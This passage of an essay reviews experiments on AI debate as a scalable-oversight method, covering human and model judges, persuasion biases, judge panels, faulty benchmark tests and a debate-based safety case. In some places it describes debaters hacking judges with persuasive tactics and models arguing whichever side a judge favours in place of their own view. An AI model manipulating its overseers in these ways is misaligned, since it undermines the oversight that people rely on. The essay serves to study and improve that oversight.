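People in that study mostly had weak opinions about the subject, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people have strong opinions. Experts had checked the 121 claims against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking bacteria and viruses. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages, including unreliable ones, but the judge could not open any of the pages it cited.

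The team chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from a survey of 650 people. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. These judges could question the models during three rounds. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' prior views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
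| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped people with mainstream views most. Their accuracy was 15 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, compared with 5 points higher for sceptics. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by 7 points from where they started, so the difference came from consultancy. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. Sceptics may have been harder for a consultant to persuade because they were used to distrusting official advice.

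The comparison between consultancy and debate is flawed because the debate judges were a more careful group with more practice. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the team then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The flaw matters less for the 7-point gain, which compares people with themselves, although careful judges may also get more out of a debate.

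Model judges did about as well as people after a debate on these claims, with GPT-4o scoring 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. GPT-4o scored 78.5% when its prompt included a human participant's demographic details and COVID-19 views and the debaters also had this information. These scores can't establish a gain because they don't include the models' accuracy without a debate. The team also ran debates on 184 claims about climate change, but only with model judges. Of these, 146 are true, so a judge that always answered "true" would score 79%.

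The study does give some indication of whether people and models go wrong on the same claims. The team put every claim that a person had judged to GPT-4o under the same procedure. After debates, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the person 67.9% of the time. If two judges who are each right about 70% of the time made their mistakes independently, they would agree on

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 58%

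of claims. The higher figure means that the mistakes overlap. Taking the reported accuracies at face value, GPT-4o was wrong on about 47% of the claims that people got wrong and 23% of those they got right. Some claims, or some debates about them, are evidently hard for both kinds of judge, but about half of the human errors were on claims that the model judged correctly. The comparison covers final verdicts only. Finding out whether people and models *gain* on the same claims would require both sets of answers from before the debates as well.

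### Whether people gain because they lack the facts

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. People hadn't heard of many of these technologies, but the models' training data probably included the facts, so the debates gave them little new information. If so, human and model judges gain differently because they start with different information, not because one follows debates better.

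Some evidence supports this explanation. In Khan and colleagues' experiments on QuALITY, where no judge could know the story, human and model judges both gained about 28 points. The explanation also fits the supersonic flight example, since the mention of Concorde may settle the question for a person who had forgotten it but gives GPT-5.2 no new information.

Already knowing the answers can't explain the rest of the results, though. It would make a judge's gain small, but several judges became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 started within half a point of each other, but one became more accurate and the other less. The three small models had the most to learn of any model and did worst. People who were less sure of their first answer also didn't clearly gain more. They improved by about 4 points more than confident people did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

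To lower the models' starting accuracy, the experimenters instructed half of the judges to hold the wrong general belief about each topic and half to hold the right one. Average accuracy before the debate was then between 50% and 54% for the five larger models. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, gains close to the human one. The other three barely changed on average. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate after the debate when instructed to hold the wrong belief, with GPT-5.2 falling from 16.7% to 5.6%.

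These figures are hard to interpret because a model acting on a false belief still has the true facts available, unlike a person who never learned them. The prompt also told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have found the honest debater unconvincing, or may have given more weight to the first instruction.

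Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate helps when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. Claude Sonnet 4 would then be too close to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small models too far below it. But people gained from debate, even though the paper supposes they are the furthest below the debaters. Carro and colleagues call the idea tentative, and with eight models and no direct measure of the gap in ability, it could be made to fit almost any pattern of results.

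### What persuasive style does to human judges

Human judges also have weaknesses that don't depend on missing facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four persuasive tactics in debates about detective stories. The debaters know the story and accuse different suspects, one of whom is the true culprit. The judge learns about the case only from their speeches.

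For each of four stories, the experimenters generated an ordinary debate and then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals. The rewritten side either raised a point early and returned to it later, used logical fallacies, used technical jargon or argued at greater length. It accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. This produced 68 debates, and each of 369 people judged one.

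The tactics moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side using a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

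The paper's title claims more than its experiment shows. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that debaters trained to win could use such tactics to hack the judge. But Liu and colleagues told the models which tactics to use and didn't train them, so they can't show that debaters would discover these tactics or prefer them to good evidence. Only one side used the tactics in any debate, and since they helped honest and dishonest debaters alike, the effects might largely cancel if both sides used the same one. Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates with six model judges, keeping one only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates selected because the tactics worked on models. The tactics also worked on people, which suggests that the two kinds of judge share some weaknesses.

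There was a larger difference by speaking order in the same data. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This resembles the bias in the small open models, but the order was fixed within each story, with the honest side first in two stories and second in the other two. The 22-point difference is therefore also a difference between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. The experiment also can't show whether debate helped, because everyone in it read a debate.

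### Panels of judges

Using several judges might help if the problem is with individual judges. Carro and colleagues tested this, partly because Voudouris and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could make judge hacking harder. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence.

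The weighted vote gave the highest overall score for human judges in the study, but voting itself contributed only a few points. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 58.6%, the average for single judges after a debate, the formula gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the groups scored. When members are right less than half the time, the formula gives their majority a lower score than their average, so voting also lowers the starting score and makes the rise look larger. Talking the debate over in small groups did not improve people's scores, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

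Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, which copies of one model rarely do. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with the assigned beliefs described above, scored 53.8% by majority vote after a debate, and seven did not do significantly better. When three copies had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. In these mixed panels, judges in the minority changed their answer more often when they were wrong (27.8%) than when they were right (11.1%). In panels of identical models, they changed it less often when they were wrong (8.6%) than when they were right (16.5%). The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

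### Two judges with the same starting point

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) includes something close to a controlled comparison of judges. Jiang, Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from three difficult collections: GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They kept 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers and one of them was right. Each model then defended its own answer for five turns, and a much weaker model judged.

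| Questions | Debaters | GPT-4o-mini, alone and after debate | Gemma-3-4B, alone and after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.6% → 63.9% | 26.2% → 50.0% |
| GPQA | GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 | 22.8% → 69.2% | 22.8% → 46.8% |
| SuperGPQA | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.3% → 68.3% | 14.4% → 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA | GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 | 18.1% → 41.7% | 18.1% → 46.2% |
| HLE | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.4% → 34.7% | 20.5% → 44.3% |
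| HLE | GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 | 17.5% → 32.6% | 20.0% → 41.3% |

The large rises are misleading because a judge working alone chooses from the full list of answers, while a debate narrows the list to two. A judge that picked a debater at random would score 50%, and the average after debate was 49.2%.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma started out equally inaccurate on GPQA, but after judging debates between the same models, GPT-4o-mini finished 14 and 22 points ahead. That difference must come from the judge. The task matters too, since GPT-4o-mini did much better than chance on GPQA but much worse than chance on HLE, where the wrong debater evidently persuaded it more often. Gemma stayed closer to 50% on both, as expected of a judge that can't follow the arguments. So the ability to follow a debate seems to help a judge only when the truth is easier to argue for, and otherwise to hurt.

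Jiang and colleagues propose replacing debate with a collaborative procedure. The two models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer after each exchange. Judges using this procedure were right 62.1% of the time on average, and it beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, debaters and judge. Judges were right 57.0% of the time with double consultancy, in which they read two independent cases, and less often with debate.

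Which form worked better depended on the judge. A further comparison added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers. The weakest judge on each set of questions did 6.3 points better with the collaborative form than with debate, while the two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge can verify an agreed answer more easily than it can decide between two sophisticated arguments.

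There is little sign that the judge verified the answers, however. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The procedure works by letting the stronger models agree on an answer, which suits a judge that has nothing to contribute. A judge who always trusted the more accurate model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than either procedure achieved. GPT-4o, the less accurate model in its pair, changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, so some of the apparent resolution may be one model deferring to the other.

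The paper also proves that the collaborative form does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough. The proof assumes that the models' stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right, and that a judge with no ability picks between two answers at random. But the HLE results show that real weak judges can do worse than random. The study also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, whereas debate is meant for cases where one of them may not be. If an honest model concedes to a confident, dishonest one, the judge sees both models agree on a wrong answer.

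### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out why people gained and most models didn't, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions and debates, and match their accuracy beforehand. Questions about events after the models' training data ends would work better for this than instructing a model to hold false beliefs, which doesn't produce a match. Neither people nor models would know the answers, so both would start near 50%. The judges should also be about equally confident, since a judge who is guessing differs from one who is sure but wrong half the time. Every debate should appear in both orders, and some judges should answer twice without reading anything in between, to show how much answers change on reflection alone.

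If people gain more from debate because they know less at the start, models that know equally little should gain about as much. If people still gain more, they are better at judging debates, or at least these debates. Results on individual questions would also show where the task is at fault, because neither people nor models would improve on the faulty questions, however little they knew at the start.

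## Whether results on tasks with an answer key carry over to tasks without one

The results so far come from questions that already had an answer key, including the controversial COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used. But people want to use debate for work that is hard to mark. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists summarising long documents, open-ended research and value judgements as examples, and Elasky and colleagues add research ideas, experimental design and long-term planning. If such work had an answer key, developers could train models on it directly and would not need a judge.

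*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can state the exact criteria. Supervision is hard when a task is fuzzy and human judgement is also systematically wrong. Debate would be most useful for these tasks, but the experiments described so far used tasks much nearer the crisp end.

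### Which datasets can test debate

Even a task with an answer key is often useless for testing debate. Its labels have to be correct, the debaters have to get some of the questions wrong, and the judge has to be weak enough to need help but strong enough to use it. In their June 2026 post, Elasky and colleagues list the datasets they gave up:

| Dataset | Contents | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
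| BigCodeBench | Python functions to complete | Wrong labels |
| APPS | Programming problems | Wrong labels |
| OMNI-Math | Olympiad mathematics | Wrong labels |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | Saturated |
| Knights and Knaves | Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI, first version | Abstract grid puzzles | Saturated |
| HumanEval+ | Short Python functions | Saturated |

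A dataset is saturated when models solve nearly every question in it except the mislabeled ones. The team kept another set of olympiad problems, but only after greatly improving its labels.

Wrong labels distort results more when the model solves more of a dataset's problems. Suppose a model writes 2,000 solutions, 1,900 of them correct, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The answer key then marks 190 solutions as incorrect, but 95 of these are correct. A perfect judge would accept those 95, and so would appear to accept half of all incorrect solutions. If the model had solved only 1,400 of the problems, the key would mark 640 solutions as incorrect, and only 70 of these, or 11%, would be correct. The distortion affects the score for rejecting incorrect solutions, where debate's gains on code and logic were largest.

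The datasets that remain are hard, self-contained and easy for software to mark. A research plan is hard too, but software can't mark it. Researchers also have to choose new tasks each time models improve. Shah and colleagues think a core difficulty is that the tasks and the gaps in ability should resemble the future gap between people and superhuman systems, but nobody yet knows what that gap will look like.

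### How debates exposed faulty tests in BigCodeBench

BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks in which a model completes a Python function and software runs an average of 5.6 tests on the result. In Elasky and Nakasako's February 2026 experiments, judges accepted 90% of incorrect solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this apparent failure of debate to faults in the benchmark.

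Task 120, for example, requires a series covering a range of days, with both end dates included. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten days, but the test only accepts nine. Both debaters wrote functions that return ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Task 939 supplies three files whose names all reduce to "txt". To pass its test, the result must contain three files with that name, which no real file system allows.

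The team then had language models read each debate together with the task, its tests and its reference solution, and report any faults. The models flagged 646 tasks, or 57%. The most common fault, with 552 reports, was a task description that could reasonably be read in two or more ways. Another 358 reports were of tests that crashed or required something impossible, and 243 were of tests so weak that a trivial program could pass them. After further review, the team revised 768 tasks and removed four.

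The team did little to check these reports. Another model reviewed five of the debates and agreed on all five, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 57%. The procedure also found nine of ten much-discussed faults that users had publicly reported. This suggests that it misses few real faults, but doesn't show how many of its reports are false alarms.

Elasky and colleagues argue that faulty tests help critics win, because a critic can truthfully say that the code will fail even when the tests are to blame. But a judge who believed such a critic would reject code that also failed the tests, which would lower the measured rate of wrongful acceptances. The team's examples fit a simpler explanation, which is that the debaters wrote code that did what the description asked, the judge recognised this, and the verdict was scored as an error because the tests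 were faulty. A better judge would therefore score worse on such tasks. It is unclear whether this explains the whole gap between 30% and 90%, but rerunning the debates on the revised tasks would show how much of it remains.

The episode is some evidence that arguments between models can expose ambiguity that a benchmark's designers missed. But the team fixed the benchmark by rewriting descriptions until each had only one reasonable reading, which removed the ambiguity typical of open-ended work.

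### What a critic could add

Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break one fuzzy judgement into several smaller claims that a judge can check more reliably. For example, the judge might check whether a scientific proposal depends on an unstated causal assumption, whether an experiment has a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or whether sections of a long piece of writing contradict each other.

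A plan to evaluate tutoring software by comparing schools that buy it with schools that don't might look sensible to a judge who knows little about education research. If a critic points out that the schools buying the software are richer, and that a table in the plan's appendix shows this, the judge can confirm it from the table without special training.

Some evidence from outside code and logic suggests that the results may carry over. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries as well as in programs, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Debate may even suit open-ended work better than mathematics in one respect, because the judge of a research plan has to assess the reasoning itself. A confirmed flaw therefore counts directly against the plan, whereas a flawed solution to a mathematics problem may still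 reach the right answer.

### Why sound arguments may be harder to recognise

A critic can prove a program wrong by finding an input on which it fails, but finding a confound doesn't prove a research plan bad, because every plan has some real weakness that a capable critic can find. How much a confound such as the schools' wealth matters depends on how much of the difference in results it explains, so the judge has to estimate the size of its effect. That can be as fuzzy a question as whether the plan was good. The proposer will call the effect small, the critic will call it large, and the judge may have nothing to check either claim against.

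*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concedes that without an objective answer, a model judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to distinguish sound arguments from persuasive, flattering or merely plausible ones. The DeepMind team calls transfer to such domains the most critical question its work leaves open. Developers training on research plans could still notice a critic that wins almost every debate, as the DeepMind critic did before the team set a word limit. But they would have no known answers for checking whether a word limit had kept the judge's verdicts accurate.

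Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, raise a separate problem about combining evidence. Suppose a report on an AI system's safety cites five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the misses are independent, all five tests will miss the flaw one time in 100,000. If the tests share a blind spot, all five may miss it one time in ten. A report that wrongly assumes independence can therefore understate the risk by a factor of 10,000 even if everything it says about each test is true, and a debate that narrows to one test will not find the error.

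A critic could instead dispute that the tests are independent by showing that all five use the same method. The judge could confirm that, but would still have to decide how closely the tests' misses are related. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of debate may fail on such tasks for lack of a good way to combine related evidence.

### Experiments on questions without an agreed answer

No published experiment seems to have run debates on research proposals, peer review, law or medicine with both a separate judge and an expert standard of correctness. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues and the DeepMind team both still listed open-ended tasks as future work. The closest experiments use questions that have no agreed answer, so they can measure what sways a judge but not whether the judge is right.

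Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times for their view on each question. They kept the 145 questions on which every model kept the same view when the question was reworded. The models then debated in pairs, with three speeches per side, before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

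All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had expressed beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, where a model counts as lying if it argues against its own view. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, and a debater will win more often when defending an opinion the judge shares, whether or not it is right. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If that figure is the share of the 24 verdicts on each question that went to the more popular side, a judge tossing a coin would score about 58%. Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's own views, so they can't separate the two explanations.

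Verdicts were less stable after consultancy, at 77.7%, so the judge was apparently easier to sway when nobody argued back. Because moral dilemmas have no answer key, we can't tell from this figure whether the consultant misled the judge or taught it something.

The study also shows that debaters rewarded only for winning might learn to appeal to the judge's values instead of defending their own view. When the experimenters described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's own view, the model often chose to defend the side the judge would favour. In debates where the sides took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

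In another comparison, a version of GPT-5 read single arguments without knowing which view the debater held. It rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when debaters argued against their own view, even though debaters were less persuasive when they did so. Two reasonable measures of a good argument therefore gave conflicting results, and there was no answer key to check which was the better guide to the truth.

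Adding more model judges doesn't solve this problem. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports 60 debates between different models, judged by an AI panel that was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers had no human experts to check the verdicts and did not base their main findings on those verdicts.

### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a system that does AI research inside a company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. Developers would use prover-estimator debate to train the system to give honest answers. The sketch covers conceptual and empirical questions but excludes those that involve value judgements.

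Many of the answers can't be checked directly, so Buhl and colleagues base their argument on a hypothetical procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. Running it would take far too much work, but their argument requires that debate reach nearly the same answers as this procedure and that those answers be mostly true. A mathematical proof could establish that debate matches the procedure, but whether the procedure finds the truth depends on the subject and on the people judging.

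Buhl and colleagues describe several reasons why results on tasks with an answer key might not carry over to tasks without one. An experienced researcher may sense that a plan is promising after seeing many others, but be unable to defend it step by step. A judge may accept a false conclusion because a key term changes meaning between two parts of the argument and the judge rules on each part separately. Judges may also share a bias. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a mistake most people make would remain even if the debaters explored every argument.

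Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that judges are good enough through trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with the truth. They acknowledge that good results there may not carry over to subjects where the truth isn't known. In those subjects, researchers could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, but they could miss biases that nobody has identified. It is also unclear how small the systematic error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

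### An experiment that would test the transfer

Research proposals would make a suitable test. Several experts would each spend hours on a proposal and answer separate questions about it, such as whether the comparison has a confound and whether the sample is large enough. A third party would withhold the experts' answers until every judge had given a verdict.

Withholding the grades matters because researchers tend to adjust prompts, word limits and formats until debate works. In a real test of transfer, they would settle these on mathematics or code, then run the debates on proposals once, without changes. They could also commit to the analysis in advance, as Liu and colleagues did when they registered their hypotheses and planned how many people would judge each debate.

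Experiments on open-ended tasks should compare debate with a strong baseline. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a survey of how researchers obtain verdicts from model judges, reports that judges on these tasks commonly take one criterion at a time and write a critique before answering yes or no, so they already look for flaws without help. Another group of judges should read a single critique from the stronger model, since this worked as well as a full debate on code and logic.

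Experts will disagree about some proposals. The team should keep these and report them separately, because dropping them would turn the experiment back into a test on tasks with clear answers. The experts' agreement with each other also gives a rough ceiling for the judges' score. If one expert matches the majority of the others 80% of the time, a rise in the judges' score from 60% to 70% would close half of the gap to that ceiling.

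Experts can also agree and be wrong, so some proposals should describe experiments that other researchers have already run but not yet published. The results would show whether a suspected flaw made a difference. The team could also insert flaws into sound proposals, which gives reliable labels but only for the kinds of flaw the team thought of. Leaving other sound proposals untouched would show how often a critic persuades the judge to reject a good one.

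Value judgements need a different standard, because experts have no special authority over them. One option is the judge's own view after days of reading and discussion. A short debate would be useful if it moved the judge from their first reaction towards that view.

Nobody seems to have run such a test, perhaps because it would take so much expert time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% at the usual significance threshold, a study needs about 350 independent verdicts per condition. If five experts each spent three hours on each of 100 proposals, they would need 1,500 hours in total.

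Grading each question separately would show which part of the hopeful case holds. If judges get better at spotting a confound but not at deciding whether the proposal is worth funding, then critics can bring out hidden flaws, but judges still can't tell how much those flaws matter. If the same models and settings that helped judges on code don't even help them spot confounds, then the gains on code depended on having something definite to check.
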